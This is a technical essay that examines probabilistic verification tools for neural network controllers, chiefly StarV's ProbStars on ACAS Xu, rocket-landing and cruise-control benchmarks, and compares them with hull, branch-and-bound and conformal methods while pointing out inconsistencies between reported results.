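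Wide cuts also rely on the Gaussian model in the tails, where there is the least evidence for it. A single Gaussian variable goes beyond five standard deviations about once in 1.7 million draws, so checking the assumed tail would take many millions of measurements. A linear plant model that is accurate for ordinary disturbances may be wrong for such large ones.

### Which links are sound

The interval formula is a theorem about the true values of U, F and T. StarV's figures also depend on numerical calculations and on a model of the system:

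| Link in the argument | Status | What would make it sound |
|---|---|---|
| Set propagation through the ReLU network and the discrete linear plant | Exact in exact arithmetic | Rational arithmetic, or rounding errors bounded at every step |
| Removing empty stars with linear programs | Exact in theory, approximate in floating point | A proof of emptiness checked in exact arithmetic for every removed star |
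| Probability of each star | Estimated | Lower and upper bounds that allow for rounding |
| Filtering | Soundly bounded only if the recorded mass is an upper bound; StarV's figures appear to be estimates | An upper bound for every dropped star |
| Truncation | Soundly bounded by adding the tail mass | Already sound if the tail mass is computed with a safe rounding margin |
| Time between steps | Not checked | An enclosure of the motion between steps, or a stricter requirement at the steps |
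| Gaussian distribution and plant model | Assumed | Bounds that hold for a whole set of distributions and model errors, with evidence that the real system belongs to it |

Antal and colleagues prove that a star is empty exactly when its predicate has no solution, so a linear program can test for emptiness. A floating-point solver may still wrongly classify a very thin star as empty, which omits its probability from U, S and F. This cannot invalidate the lower end of the interval, but it can make the upper end too low. Classifying an empty star as nonempty is harmless because its probability is zero.

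A tool can avoid wrongly removing a star by requiring a proof that its constraints Cα ≤ d have no solution. If they have none, there are multipliers y ≥ 0 with yᵀC = 0 and yᵀd < 0. These multipliers are the proof, because multiplying the inequalities by them and adding the results gives 0 ≤ yᵀd, a contradiction. A program can check them exactly by multiplying and adding fractions. If the check fails, the tool keeps the star.

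The time steps also affect the lower and upper bounds differently. In his slides, Tran defines temporal requirements over a sequence of sets X₀, X₁, …, X_t, one for each step. A collision at any step is a real collision in the model, so U remains a lower bound on the probability that a collision ever occurs. However, the upper bound does not account for violations that begin and end between two steps.

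A stricter requirement can extend the guarantee to the times between steps. Suppose the cruise controller's margin over the required gap cannot change faster than 10 metres per second. With steps 0.1 seconds apart, every instant is within 0.05 seconds of a step, so the margin can be at most 0.5 metres smaller than at the nearest step. If the tool adds 0.5 metres to the required gap at every step, the upper bound covers the whole manoeuvre. The limit on the rate of change has to hold only for draws within the cuts, because T already accounts for the others.

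Goubault and colleagues use a probability box instead of assuming a single distribution. The box is a pair of curves that enclose a variable's cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability that the variable is at most x, for every x. It can represent, for example, a Gaussian whose mean is known only to lie between 0 and 1. The resulting bounds hold for every distribution in the box.

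Their method divides each input's range into intervals and gives each interval a weight. For every combination of intervals, it computes a set that contains all the corresponding outputs. The total weight of the sets that lie entirely in the unsafe region is a lower bound on the probability of an unsafe output, and the total weight of all sets that touch the region is an upper bound. The method uses no random sampling. In a test with two independent, truncated normal inputs, 10 intervals per input gave bounds of 0 and 0.1 on the probability that one output was at least 2. With 1,000 intervals per input, the bounds narrowed to 0.066 and 0.067, and the calculation took three seconds. That resolution requires a million combinations for two inputs and would need 10¹⁵ for five, so with five inputs the method has to use coarser intervals, which give looser bounds. Boetius and colleagues also compute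 bounds instead of estimates, but they refine the input regions step by step rather than using a fixed grid.

### The words "exact" and "precise"

Tran and colleagues take the word "exact" from reachability analysis, where they use it for methods that are both sound and complete. In StarV's quantitative mode, "exact" means that the algorithm follows every star. The word is justified in this sense because, in exact arithmetic, the sum of the Gaussian integrals equals the violation probability within the cuts. Few other methods achieve this for a continuous input distribution.

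The claim applies to the sum as a mathematical expression, not to the number StarV prints, which is a sum of numerical approximations. Readers could easily conclude that an exact run involves no estimate, because Tran's slides list exact computation and estimation as alternatives and the StarV paper uses the phrase "precise probability".

Two unfiltered results for the same network and property differ by a factor of about two. Goubault and colleagues list the 2023 value as 1.87 × 10⁻⁵, while the StarV paper gives 9.07 × 10⁻⁶. The input distributions appear to be the same, since Goubault and colleagues describe the 2023 inputs as independent Gaussians with bounds three standard deviations from the mean, which matches the input mass in the StarV paper. If so, at least one of the two "exact" values is wrong by a factor of 1.4 or more.

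Reported intervals can also conflict. Tran's slides give probability intervals for the event that, at some step within the horizon, the two cars are too close and remain so for the next five steps. A longer horizon cannot make this event less likely, but the interval falls from 0.01902–0.01907 for 20 steps to 0.0121–0.0125 for 30. Unless the inputs differed or the slide contains a misprint, the two intervals cannot both be sound.

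## Tests on single networks: collision avoidance and rocket landing

StarV's developers tested ProbStars on single networks for aircraft collision avoidance and rocket landing. Both kinds of network are meant for control loops, but these tests run them once per input, without a plant or later time steps. The networks have only five or nine input variables, so disagreements between the results cannot come from accumulated noise or a long horizon.

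### The collision-avoidance networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that traditionally takes its advice from a large lookup table. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) explains that 45 ReLU networks approximate this table using less memory and time. Each network takes the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle at which it appears, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft, and computes a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right. The aircraft follows the advisory with the lowest score. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time left until the aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values). For example, network 1-6 is used for the first advisory and the sixth time value.

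Tran and colleagues test three requirements from a standard list:

- Property 2 covers a distant intruder that is much slower than the own aircraft. "Clear of conflict" must not have the highest score, which would make it the worst of the five options.
- Property 3 covers an intruder straight ahead that is approaching. "Clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score, which would make it the advice.
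- Property 4 makes the same demand for an intruder straight ahead that is moving away, but more slowly than the own aircraft.

For property 2, Boetius and colleagues list a distance of at least about 55,948 feet (17 kilometres), an own speed of at least 1,145 feet per second and an intruder speed of at most 60 feet per second. Each of the three properties is violated when one score is above, or below, all four others. For each property, the unsafe region is therefore a single polytope with four constraints, so no draw can be counted twice because of overlapping regions.

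Many of the networks violate property 2, but the violations are hard to find. According to *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023), 34 of the 45 networks violate it. The algorithm in *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* examines, one after another, the regions on which a network is affine. It identified the networks that violate properties 3 and 4 after examining a single region, but for property 2 it needed up to 10,000 regions to identify most of the violating networks.

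### What the input probabilities reveal

Tran and colleagues report an input mass of 0.986574 for properties 2 and 3 and 0.989244 for property 4. These are the fifth and fourth powers of 0.997300, the probability that a Gaussian variable stays within three standard deviations of its mean. The power is lower for property 4 because it fixes the intruder's heading at zero, which leaves four random inputs.

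The cuts probably coincide with the edges of each property's input region. If so, the tail consists of inputs to which the property does not apply. For property 2, a tail draw might be an intruder closer than 17 kilometres. The reported maximum of 1.3% for network 1-6 would then consist almost entirely of inputs that cannot violate the property. The probability given that the input lies within the region is more useful, and it equals 9.07 × 10⁻⁶ divided by 0.986574, or 9.19 × 10⁻⁶.

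The StarV paper does not connect its Gaussian with recorded encounters, so the probability it computes is not the probability of bad advice on a real flight, or of a mid-air collision. A different distribution over the same region would give a different probability. Boetius and colleagues use a uniform distribution for property 2. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* counts unsafe points on a fine grid, which also gives every part of the region equal weight, and finds a violation rate of at least 2.35% for network 2-7. These results cannot confirm or refute a probability that StarV computes for a Gaussian.

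### StarV's results

Tran and colleagues report running StarV on 16 cores of a desktop computer with an Intel Core i7-6950X processor and 126 GiB of memory. (The processor has ten physical cores with two threads each, so they presumably mean 16 parallel processes.) They computed violation bounds for 90 queries in about 24 hours. Queries took between 5 seconds and 2 hours, averaging about 16 minutes. If they ran each pair of network and property once with filtering and once without, as in the rows they published, the 90 queries cover 45 pairs.

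The published rows cover three pairs. The probabilities are for draws within the cuts, without rescaling:

| Network and property | Filter threshold | Output stars | Unsafe stars | Violation probability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-6, property 2 | none | 376,352 | 80,621 | 9.07 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,287 s |
| 1-6, property 2 | 10⁻⁵ | 4,874 | 2,662 | 3.88 × 10⁻⁶ to 0.0538 | 228 s |
| 1-7, property 3 | none | 500 | 500 | 0.986574 | 7.5 s |
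| 1-7, property 3 | 10⁻⁵ | 190 | 190 | 0.984972 to 0.985307 | 6.6 s |
| 1-9, property 4 | none | 471 | 471 | 0.989244 | 7.2 s |
| 1-9, property 4 | 10⁻⁵ | 142 | 142 | 0.989244 | 5.4 s |

For network 1-6, more than a fifth of the output stars are unsafe, but together they hold only about one hundred-thousandth of the probability. Filtering made this run 5.6 times faster. It kept only 3% of the unsafe stars, but these account for 43% of the unsafe probability, so the lower bound stays fairly close to the result of the full run. The upper bound, however, is about 5,900 times that result. The filtered interval is therefore enough to show that the probability of a violation is below 6%, but not that it is below 1%.

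Networks 1-7 and 1-9 are easy cases because every output star is unsafe. The violation probability therefore equals the input mass, and a single test input would expose the fault. Filtering saves a second or two. For network 1-9, it removes 329 of the 471 final stars without changing the first six decimals of the result.

Tran and colleagues also ran three tools that check whether a violation exists but don't compute its probability. For network 1-6, nnenum and Marabou, which stop at the first counterexample, found one in 1.6 and 167 seconds. NNV, which searches for all counterexamples, took 13,740 seconds, over ten times as long as StarV's full run. The StarV paper describes its results as consistent with those of the three tools, but they agree only in the sense that they reach the same answer on whether a violation exists. The only independent check of the probabilities is a Monte Carlo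 run (plain random sampling) with 10 million samples per query.

### Four hits instead of 91

For network 1-6, the Monte Carlo run found four violations in 10 million draws, an estimated probability of 4 × 10⁻⁷. At StarV's probability of 9.07 × 10⁻⁶, the expected number of violations would be about 91, and the chance of seeing four or fewer would be about 10⁻³³. The 95% confidence interval for the Monte Carlo estimate is roughly 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.0 × 10⁻⁶, and StarV's result is nine times the upper end.

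Fewer draws, a misplaced decimal point or rescaling would not explain the gap between StarV's result and the sampler's. Even if the sampler used fewer draws than the paper claims, an estimate of 4 × 10⁻⁷ requires at least 2.5 million. With that number, the sampler would have found one hit where StarV's result predicts 23, which has a chance of about three in a billion. If a decimal point was misplaced and the sampler found 40 hits, that would still be more than five standard deviations below the predicted 91. Rescaling only raises the prediction from 91 to 92.

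Several other causes remain possible:

- The sampler and StarV may have used different input distributions. For networks 1-7 and 1-9 the sampler returned a probability of 1, where StarV returned the input mass, so the sampler apparently drew only inputs within the cuts. But any distribution confined to the cuts would give 1 for these networks, including a uniform one. The two easy cases therefore do not show that the sampler used the right Gaussian. A difference in how the two programs scale the network's inputs would have a similar effect.
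- StarV's estimates for the stars may be too high. An error of about 10⁻¹⁰ per star would explain the full run, but not the filtered one. The filtered run has only 2,662 unsafe stars, so the same error would add less than 3 × 10⁻⁷ to its lower bound. This bound is 3.88 × 10⁻⁶, which predicts 39 hits and is also incompatible with four. An estimation error that explains both runs has to be larger for the stars that survive filtering.
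- StarV may count some draws more than once. To explain the gap, an average unsafe draw would have to appear in at least nine stars. The totals for networks 1-7 and 1-9 match the input mass and show no sign of such double counting, unless the tool caps its totals.
- The two programs may test different unsafe regions, for example because one of them treats the sign of the scores differently.

The published numbers are not enough to tell which of these explanations is correct, but an experiment that needs little computation could narrow them down. StarV computes the set of inputs that corresponds to each unsafe star, with 80,621 such sets reported for the full run. One could draw inputs from these sets and run the network on them. If the outputs are safe, the sets are wrong. If the outputs are unsafe and no input lies in two sets, the error must be in the sets' probabilities or in the sampler.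 One could also check whether the sampler's four unsafe inputs lie in any of the sets, to see whether the sets miss unsafe inputs.

Tran and colleagues argue that the low probability shows the efficiency of ProbStars, because Monte Carlo sampling needs many draws and may run out of memory. But the 10 million draws took 223 seconds, compared with 1,287 for the full StarV run. For a true probability of 9.07 × 10⁻⁶, that many draws give a relative error of about 10%, which is enough to distinguish 91 hits from four. Reducing the error to 1% would take about a hundred times as many draws and nearly seven hours. A program can avoid running out of memory by processing the draws in batches and keeping only the count. However, StarV also maps the unsafe inputs, which sampling does not.

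### An interval that excludes the full result

The filtered interval for network 1-7 should contain the input mass of 0.986574, but it ends below that value. The 190 stars kept after filtering have a combined probability of 0.984972, so the dropped stars should account for the remaining 0.001602. StarV recorded only 0.000335 for them, about a fifth of that amount.

One possible cause is that the program dropped some stars without recording their probability. The full run has 310 more final stars than the filtered one. Each nonempty dropped star would have led to at least one of these 310, so the filter dropped at most 310 nonempty stars. For their probabilities to total 0.001602, the average would have to be at least 5.2 × 10⁻⁶, more than half the filter threshold. That is possible, but the probabilities would have to cluster just below the threshold. In network 1-9, by contrast, the dropped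 stars have a total probability of less than one millionth.

The other main possibility is an error in the estimated probabilities of the surviving stars. If their total were 0.13% too low, the interval would miss the correct value by the observed amount. Such an error would be unsurprising with random sampling, but the unfiltered total for the same network agrees with the input mass to six decimals. Either the same estimator was much less accurate in one run than in the other, the program corrected the full total afterwards, or the runs used different program versions or settings. The conflicting 2023 results for this network also point to estimation error in at least some of the runs.

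The reported maximum over the untruncated Gaussian has the same error. It should be 1, because all samples within the truncation bounds are unsafe and those in the tail might be, but the filtered run gives 0.998733. That value may still be above the true probability, depending on how many tail samples lead to a violation.

### The rocket lander

The 2023 paper that introduced ProbStars used a rocket-landing controller as its second benchmark. The 2025 StarV paper omits this benchmark. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) reuse and describe the controllers in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*. The task is to land the first stage of a SpaceX Falcon 9 on a platform at sea. The network has nine inputs, five hidden layers of 20 ReLU neurons and three outputs. Six inputs describe the rocket's horizontal and vertical position, its two velocities,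 its tilt angle θ and its rate of rotation ω. The other three are the previous commands for the main engine's thrust, the engine's angle φ and the side thrust F_S, and the outputs are the new values of these commands.

The two safety properties concern tilt. The first requires at least one of the new values of φ and F_S to be negative when θ is between −20 and −6 degrees, ω is negative, and the previous values of φ and F_S are zero or negative. The second is nearly a mirror image, with θ between 6 and 20 degrees and at least one new value required to be positive. For inputs in its range, each property is violated only when both new values fail its sign condition. For the first, this means φ ≥ 0 and F_S ≥ 0, which adds two rows to a star's predicate.

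Li and colleagues compared ProbStar with their own method on two controllers, using a threshold of 10⁻³ for both. The results below are without parallel computing. The width is the distance between the lower and upper bounds on the probability of a safe output.

| Controller and property | ProbStar width | ProbStar time | Hull width | Hull time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, property 1 | 0.715 | 418 s | 0.651 | 172 s |
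| 0, property 2 | 0.832 | 598 s | 0.263 | 85 s |
| 1, property 1 | 0.554 | 438 s | 0.230 | 71 s |
| 1, property 2 | 0.357 | 320 s | 0.079 | 23 s |

An interval of width 0.832 is almost useless, and it is this wide because filtering discards most of the probability. Even if the width includes the tail mass of nine variables cut at three standard deviations, the filter must have dropped at least about 800 stars, each with a probability below 10⁻³. With nine inputs, the probability is spread over many more small regions than with five, so a threshold that looks low can remove nearly all of it.

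The hull method has trouble too, with an interval 0.651 wide for the first controller and property 1. Li and colleagues filtered every run, so the table does not show how ProbStar would have performed without filtering.

### How the hull method works

A probabilistic hull, in the sense of Li and colleagues, is a box in the input space whose sides line up with the Gaussian's axes, so computing its probability needs no sampling. The algorithm tries to fill the input space with boxes on which the network is entirely safe or entirely unsafe:

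1. Start with one box that contains more than 99.999% of the probability.
2. Take the undecided box with the largest probability, draw points in it and run the network on them. If both safe and unsafe outputs occur, favour points whose outputs lie close to the safety boundary.
3. Fit a regression tree to the points. Such a tree divides the box repeatedly along one axis at a time, so its leaves are smaller boxes.
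4. Use CROWN, a tool that encloses the network's output between linear functions, to try to prove each small box safe or unsafe. Boxes that resist both proofs remain undecided.
5. Repeat until no undecided box has a probability above the threshold.

As in branch and bound, the safe boxes give a lower bound on the probability of a safe output and the unsafe boxes give an upper bound. Random points only affect where the algorithm cuts, so an unlucky draw widens the interval but cannot make it wrong. The bounds also hold for the untruncated Gaussian without a separate correction, because everything outside the starting box counts as undecided.

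For each of nine ACAS Xu networks, tested on property 2 with a threshold of 10⁻⁵, the hull method gave a narrower interval than ProbStar. The hull intervals were between 0.015 and 0.076 wide, and the ProbStar intervals were between 0.046 and 0.120 wide. In parallel runs, the hull method took 47 to 386 seconds and ProbStar took 145 to 747 seconds.

Several details weaken this comparison. The hull method ran on an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, while ProbStar can run only on a CPU. Li and colleagues also tried 250 combinations of settings for their method on network 1-6 with property 2, then included that network in the results. The hull method's advantage was greatest on that network, where its interval was four times narrower and its run nearly seven times faster. On the other eight networks, its intervals were 11% to 62% narrower and its runs 1.1 to 3 times faster.

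Some of the running times also seem questionable. In all nine rows, ProbStar takes 8.996 times as long without parallel computing as with it. Measured times would vary more, so one column was probably calculated from the other. For the rocket lander, two different queries have the same parallel time of 225.331 seconds, although their times without parallel computing differ by 160 seconds.

The ProbStar row for network 1-6 does not match StarV's own results. Its interval for the probability of a safe output, 0.9337 to 0.9972, implies a violation probability of at least 0.0028, about 300 times the result of StarV's full run. With the same distribution and cuts, a filtered run cannot find more unsafe probability than a full one. The lower end of the interval is close to the 0.9327 from StarV's filtered run, so the input distributions may well be the same. If they are, at least one of the programs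 has produced a wrong number.

Li and colleagues also reverse the wording of property 2, counting an output as unsafe when "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. This may be a slip in the text. With a slow intruder 17 kilometres away, a network that works properly should usually advise "clear of conflict", so safe probabilities above 0.87 on all nine networks would be surprising under this wording.

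Their claim that ProbStar handles only ReLU networks is out of date. Tran and colleagues added LeakyReLU, satlin and satlins to StarV's quantitative analysis in 2025. The hull method still supports more activation functions, including the hyperbolic tangent (tanh). On tanh versions of the nine networks, Li and colleagues obtained intervals between 0.014 and 0.078 wide in 60 to 1,339 seconds.

For the uncut Gaussian, StarV's unfiltered run on network 1-6 gives an interval 0.0134 wide, slightly narrower than the hull method's 0.0153, but it took 1,287 seconds instead of 47 and the ends of its interval are estimates. Almost all of StarV's width is tail mass. The hull method found almost no unsafe probability in this network, and its upper bound on safety rounds to 1.000000, so the rounded result does not show that a violation exists. Its interval for the violation probability, 0 to 0.0153, contains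 both 9.07 × 10⁻⁶ and the sampler's 4 × 10⁻⁷. The undecided probability would have to shrink by a factor of nearly 2,000 before the interval could exclude either value.

### Guarantees of the other methods

Branch and bound, the method of Boetius and colleagues, gives the same type of guarantee as the hulls. Li and colleagues tested a basic version that always halves a box along its longest side. It reached the two-hour limit on all nine ACAS Xu networks, and their table shows no bounds for it. This omission makes the method look worse than it is, because branch and bound has valid bounds whenever it stops. On the tanh networks, for which they did report bounds, its intervals were between 0.016 and 0.232 wide after at most half an hour. The hull intervals were narrower in all nine cases, though by only 13% in the closest one. A branch and bound implementation with a more refined way of choosing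 cuts could do better.

Goubault and Putot's Dempster-Shafer zonotopes also give sound bounds, computed from weighted pieces of the input space. A zonotope is a star whose predicate variables can each take any value in a fixed interval, independently of the others. Because the probabilities are attached to the input pieces, the zonotopes, unlike ProbStars, can include the extra variables introduced by relaxed ReLUs. In the StarV paper, Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the zonotope method handles much more general input uncertainties and gives guaranteed results. However, dividing each of five inputs into just 10 intervals produces 100,000 pieces.

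*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent probabilistic method that scales to far larger networks but gives a weaker guarantee. It uses conformal inference, a statistical technique that predicts the size of future errors from the errors on a calibration sample. The software trains a simpler model to approximate the network and measures that model's errors on a calibration sample of fresh random inputs. It then enlarges the simpler model's output set by an error size that the sample rarely exceeds. The result is an ordinary star, which the software can check against the unsafe region with a linear program.

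The guarantee has two levels. With at least 99.9% confidence over the choice of the calibration sample, a new random input has at least a 99.9% probability of producing an output inside the star. Tumlin and colleagues use 9,230 calibration inputs. This is exactly the smallest number for which the second-largest error is a safe choice. If that error covered less than 99.9% of all inputs, at most one of 9,230 draws would exceed it with a probability below

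0.999⁹²³⁰ + 9,230 × 0.001 × 0.999⁹²²⁹ ≈ 0.000999.

If the star does not touch the unsafe region, the probability of a violation is at most 0.1%, with 99.9% confidence. This bound would be too loose to settle the dispute over network 1-6, which concerns probabilities at least a hundred times smaller. A bound of 10⁻⁵ at the same confidence would require about 690,000 calibration inputs, even if the program used the largest error.

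For a single fixed requirement, plain sampling gives the same type of result with similar computation, since 6,905 draws without a violation also bound the violation probability at 0.1% with 99.9% confidence. The star is more useful for checking several requirements against the same output set.

Tumlin and colleagues tested the conformal mode on TinyYOLO, an object detector, and confirmed three properties in 111 to 132 seconds each. They ran ACAS Xu only with NNV3's deterministic modes, which give yes-or-no answers, so these runs provide no probabilities to compare with StarV's. On 20 instances of property 3, the exact star method proved 8 safe, found 3 violations and reached the 900-second time limit on 9. The over-approximate method proved 10 safe, found 3 violations and left 7 undecided, averaging 0.7 seconds per instance.

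## Tests over time: driving controllers and large linear systems

The collision-avoidance and rocket tests check one network output at a time. Requirements on a car usually concern a whole manoeuvre. For example, the gap to the car ahead must never become too short, or must recover within half a second if it does. StarV uses ProbStar Temporal Logic (ProbStarTL) to express such requirements. Tran and colleagues have applied this logic to an adaptive cruise controller and to large linear systems.

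### From a formula to sets of draws

A ProbStarTL formula refers to a trace, which is a sequence of ProbStars X₀, X₁, …, X_T with one set per time step. All sets in a trace use the same predicate variables, so one draw of α fixes the state at every step, x(t) = c_t + V_t α. A condition p·x(t) ≤ q on the state therefore becomes a condition on α,

(pV_t)α ≤ q − p·c_t,

which is one more row for the predicate. The operators determine which rows belong together:

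- "And" puts the rows of both conditions into one list.
- "Or" keeps the two lists as alternatives.
- "Next" applies a condition one step later.
- "Always" (□) over an interval joins the conditions at all its steps with "and".
- "Eventually" (◇) joins them with "or".

Tran abbreviates the rule for "always" on his slides, so the interval seems to be measured from step 0. In a nested formula, the interval has to be measured from the current step, as his wording "for the next 5 steps" implies.

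ProbStarTL only allows bounded time intervals, so StarV can build the "until" operator from the other operators. "A until B, within two steps" means that B holds now, or A holds now and B holds one step later, or A holds now and one step later and B holds two steps later.

StarV first rewrites the formula as a list of alternatives, each a set of conditions joined by "and". Tran and colleagues call this the abstract disjunctive normal form because it does not yet involve a trace. StarV then inserts the centres and generators of each trace, which turns every alternative into a polytope in α, that is, a ProbStar Sᵢ. The formula holds for the draws in the union of S₁ to Sₙ.

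The number of alternatives depends on how the operators are nested. "Eventually within T steps" has T + 1 alternatives. But if a condition must hold at least once in every three-step window, for ten successive starting steps, multiplying out the formula gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 alternatives before simplification.

### A formula over three steps

Suppose a car's margin over the required gap at step t is m(t) = α₁ + tα₂, where α₁ and α₂ are independent standard normal variables. The first is the margin at the start and the second is its change per step. The Gaussian has no cuts here, which keeps the arithmetic exact. Consider the formula

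◇[0,1] □[0,1] (m ≤ 0),

which means that two consecutive unsafe steps begin at step 0 or at step 1. It has two alternatives:

- S₁: α₁ ≤ 0 and α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0, so steps 0 and 1 are unsafe.
- S₂: α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0 and α₁ + 2α₂ ≤ 0, so steps 1 and 2 are unsafe.

Each set is a wedge with its tip at the origin. The joint distribution of two independent standard normals is the same in every direction, so a wedge's probability is its angle divided by 360 degrees.

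| Set | Angle | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| S₁ | 135.0° | 0.375 |
| S₂ | 161.6° | 0.449 |
| S₁ and S₂ | 116.6° | 0.324 |

The first two probabilities add up to 0.824, but this sum counts the draws with three unsafe steps twice. Subtracting their probability, 0.324, gives 0.500. The same value also follows from the fact that m(1) is the average of m(0) and m(2). If m(1) is negative, at least one of its neighbours is too, so the formula holds exactly when m(1) ≤ 0, which has probability one half.

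### Adding up overlapping alternatives

For n alternatives, the same correction becomes the inclusion-exclusion sum

Pr(S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sₙ) = Σ Pr(Sᵢ) − Σ Pr(Sᵢ ∩ Sⱼ) + Σ Pr(Sᵢ ∩ Sⱼ ∩ Sₖ) − …,

where each pair, triple and so on appears once. (Tran's slide writes the second sum over all j ≠ i, which would count every pair twice if taken literally.) The sum has up to 2ⁿ − 1 terms. For 31 alternatives that is 2,147,483,647, and each term is a Gaussian integral that the tool has to estimate.

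StarV's approximate algorithm computes only a lower and an upper bound. On Tran's slide, the lower bound is the largest single Pr(Sᵢ), because a union is at least as likely as any of its parts. The simplest upper bound is the sum of all Pr(Sᵢ), capped at the input mass. In the three-step example, these bounds are 0.449 and 0.824, a wide interval around 0.5.

When the alternatives are successive time windows, a better upper bound needs only n − 1 additional terms. One subtracts the overlap of each window with the next:

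Pr(S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sₙ) ≤ Σ Pr(Sᵢ) − Σ Pr(Sᵢ ∩ Sᵢ₊₁).

A draw that lies in k of the windows lies in at most k − 1 of these overlaps, so the formula still counts it at least once. The formula counts it exactly once if its windows are consecutive, which happens whenever a car's unsafe steps form a single unbroken stretch. The bound is then the exact probability. For 31 windows, the bound requires 61 integrals instead of two billion. Nothing in the published descriptions indicates that StarV uses it.

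The program can simply add the sets' probabilities when the sets overlap only on boundaries of probability zero. Sets from different traces meet this condition if each set includes all of its trace's ReLU splits, because every draw follows only one sequence of splits. The program has to include all of them even for a requirement about an early step. For example, the noise-free loop with one neuron has one trace for x(0) ≥ 0 and another for x(0) ≤ 0. If a program evaluated "x(0) ≥ 1" on both traces with only the initial predicate, it would count the probability of 0.157 twice.

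Within a trace, one can often make the alternatives disjoint by splitting on the first step at which an event occurs. "Unsafe at some step" then becomes "unsafe at step 0", "safe at step 0 and unsafe at step 1", and so on. One can also compute the violation probability by subtracting the probability of "always safe" from the input mass. "Always safe" is a single polytope if the safe region at each step is a polytope. The subtraction is unreliable for rare violations because the two numbers are nearly equal.

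Inclusion-exclusion has a similar weakness because it subtracts some estimates from others. A sound upper bound on the total would need upper bounds on the added terms and lower bounds on the subtracted terms.

### The cruise controller and a rival method

In the cruise-control test, Tran and colleagues compared ProbStarTL with the NeuroSymbolic method on the network with five layers of 20 neurons. Hashemi, Hoxha and colleagues developed the NeuroSymbolic method for requirements in Signal Temporal Logic in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to the Verification of Temporal Logic Properties* (2023). This logic can assign each trajectory a robustness value, which is positive if the trajectory satisfies the requirement and negative if it violates it. For a simple condition such as "margin at least zero", the robustness is the margin itself. "And" and "always" take the smallest of the robustness values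 they combine, while "or" and "eventually" take the largest.

A ReLU network can compute these operations, because

max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b) and min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b).

Hashemi and colleagues therefore turn the formula into a ReLU network. If the plant and the controller are also ReLU networks, checking the requirement becomes a reachability problem for one large network whose output is the robustness. If the whole output range is positive, every trajectory satisfies the requirement.

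This translation could also work with probabilities. Fainekos (2024), in *Synthesis and Verification of Neural Feedback Controllers for Temporal Logic Tasks*, lists probabilistic reachability as an additional benefit and gives noisy sensing as the motivation. ReLU splits produce disjoint pieces, so their probabilities could be added without inclusion-exclusion. In the three-step example, the network for the formula would split the plane once, at α₂ = 0. The draws that satisfy the formula have probability 0.375 on one side and 0.125 on the other, for a total of 0.5. The drawback is a larger network with more neurons to split. Tran and colleagues instead define satisfaction through constraints on α. They argue that this lets them compute the probability of satisfaction and avoids reachability analysis of a large network.

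Both methods checked the same requirement, which the StarV paper identifies as the third property of Hashemi and colleagues:

| Steps | ProbStarTL: probability of satisfaction | Time | NeuroSymbolic: range of robustness | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9512 | 1.8 s | 26.9 to 48.2 | 13.5 s |
| 20 | 0.9512 | 5.9 s | 26.9 to 48.2 | 76.0 s |
| 30 | 0.9512 | 9.1 s | 26.9 to 48.2 | 137.2 s |
| 50 | 0.9512 | 29.0 s | 24.1 to 44.3 | 356.7 s |

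ProbStarTL was 7.6 to 15 times faster. Unlike the probability it returns, however, the other method's robustness range shows how far the worst trajectory stays from a violation, and that this distance shrinks somewhere between 30 and 50 steps.

### Why 0.9512 is not a five per cent risk

The value 0.9512 matches the probability mass left after cutting four Gaussian inputs at 2.5 standard deviations, which suggests that the run found no violations within the cuts. The NeuroSymbolic results confirm this if both methods used the same initial set, because the robustness is positive over the whole set.

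Some doubt remains because Tran and colleagues do not report the cruise controller's input mass or the mean, covariance and cuts of its initial distribution. But they describe the two methods' results as consistent, which would be hard to justify if one method had found violations in 4.9% of cases.

The missing 4.9% is therefore almost certainly probability in the tails that were cut off, not a risk of failure. Widening the cuts to four standard deviations would raise the reported value to 0.9997 without any change to the car, provided that the controller also satisfies the requirement throughout the larger set.

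The test shows that ProbStarTL can carry the sets and the formula through 50 steps in half a minute, but it provides no evidence about the accuracy of a small violation probability or of the inclusion-exclusion sum. If every draw satisfies the requirement, an ordinary star set can prove it with linear programs, and the probability follows from the product formula for a box.

### A probability that falls as the horizon grows

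Tran's slides contain a cruise-control test with a less trivial answer. Its formula is

◇[0,T] (gap ≤ d_safe ∧ □[0,5] gap ≤ d_safe),

where d_safe is the required gap. The first condition is redundant, because the "always" interval begins at the current step. The formula thus describes six consecutive steps with too short a gap. The slides give these bounds on its probability:

| T | Lower bound | Upper bound |
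|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.37 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.41 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 20 | 0.01902 | 0.01907 |
| 30 | 0.0121 | 0.0125 |

The slides don't explain why the probability falls between T = 20 and T = 30. It cannot fall if the initial distribution is the same, because the formula for T = 30 includes all 21 alternatives from the formula for T = 20 and adds ten more.

The sentence accompanying the formula suggests instead that if the cars are too close, they must remain so for the next five steps. If this condition had to hold at every step up to T, its probability could fall over a longer horizon, but it could not rise between T = 10 and T = 20. The condition would also hold for every manoeuvre in which the cars never get too close, so its probability should normally be high at T = 10, where six unsafe steps in a row are almost impossible. It therefore cannot explain the table.

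Besides different inputs or a misprint, the cause could be a trace that ends too early. The slides neither confirm nor exclude this conjecture. Checking the window that starts at step 20 requires the sets for steps 20 to 25. Suppose the program computes only X₀ to X₂₀ and applies "always" to the steps that remain. A draw then satisfies the formula if the gap is too short at step 20 alone. If the cars are too close only at steps 18 to 21, the draw counts for T = 20 but not for T = 30, so the reported probability can fall. Both numbers could then be accurate for the events that the program checked, but 0.019 would not be the probability of the printed formula. Extending each trace by five steps would show whether this is the cause.

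Estimation error or bounds that do not enclose the sum could also be responsible. The two cruise-control tests don't help us decide between these explanations, because the slides specify neither the controller nor the initial distribution. If both tests used the same controller and initial distribution, and the third property of Hashemi and colleagues requires the same safe distance, the results would contradict each other, because one test found no violations and the other found a violation probability of over 1%.

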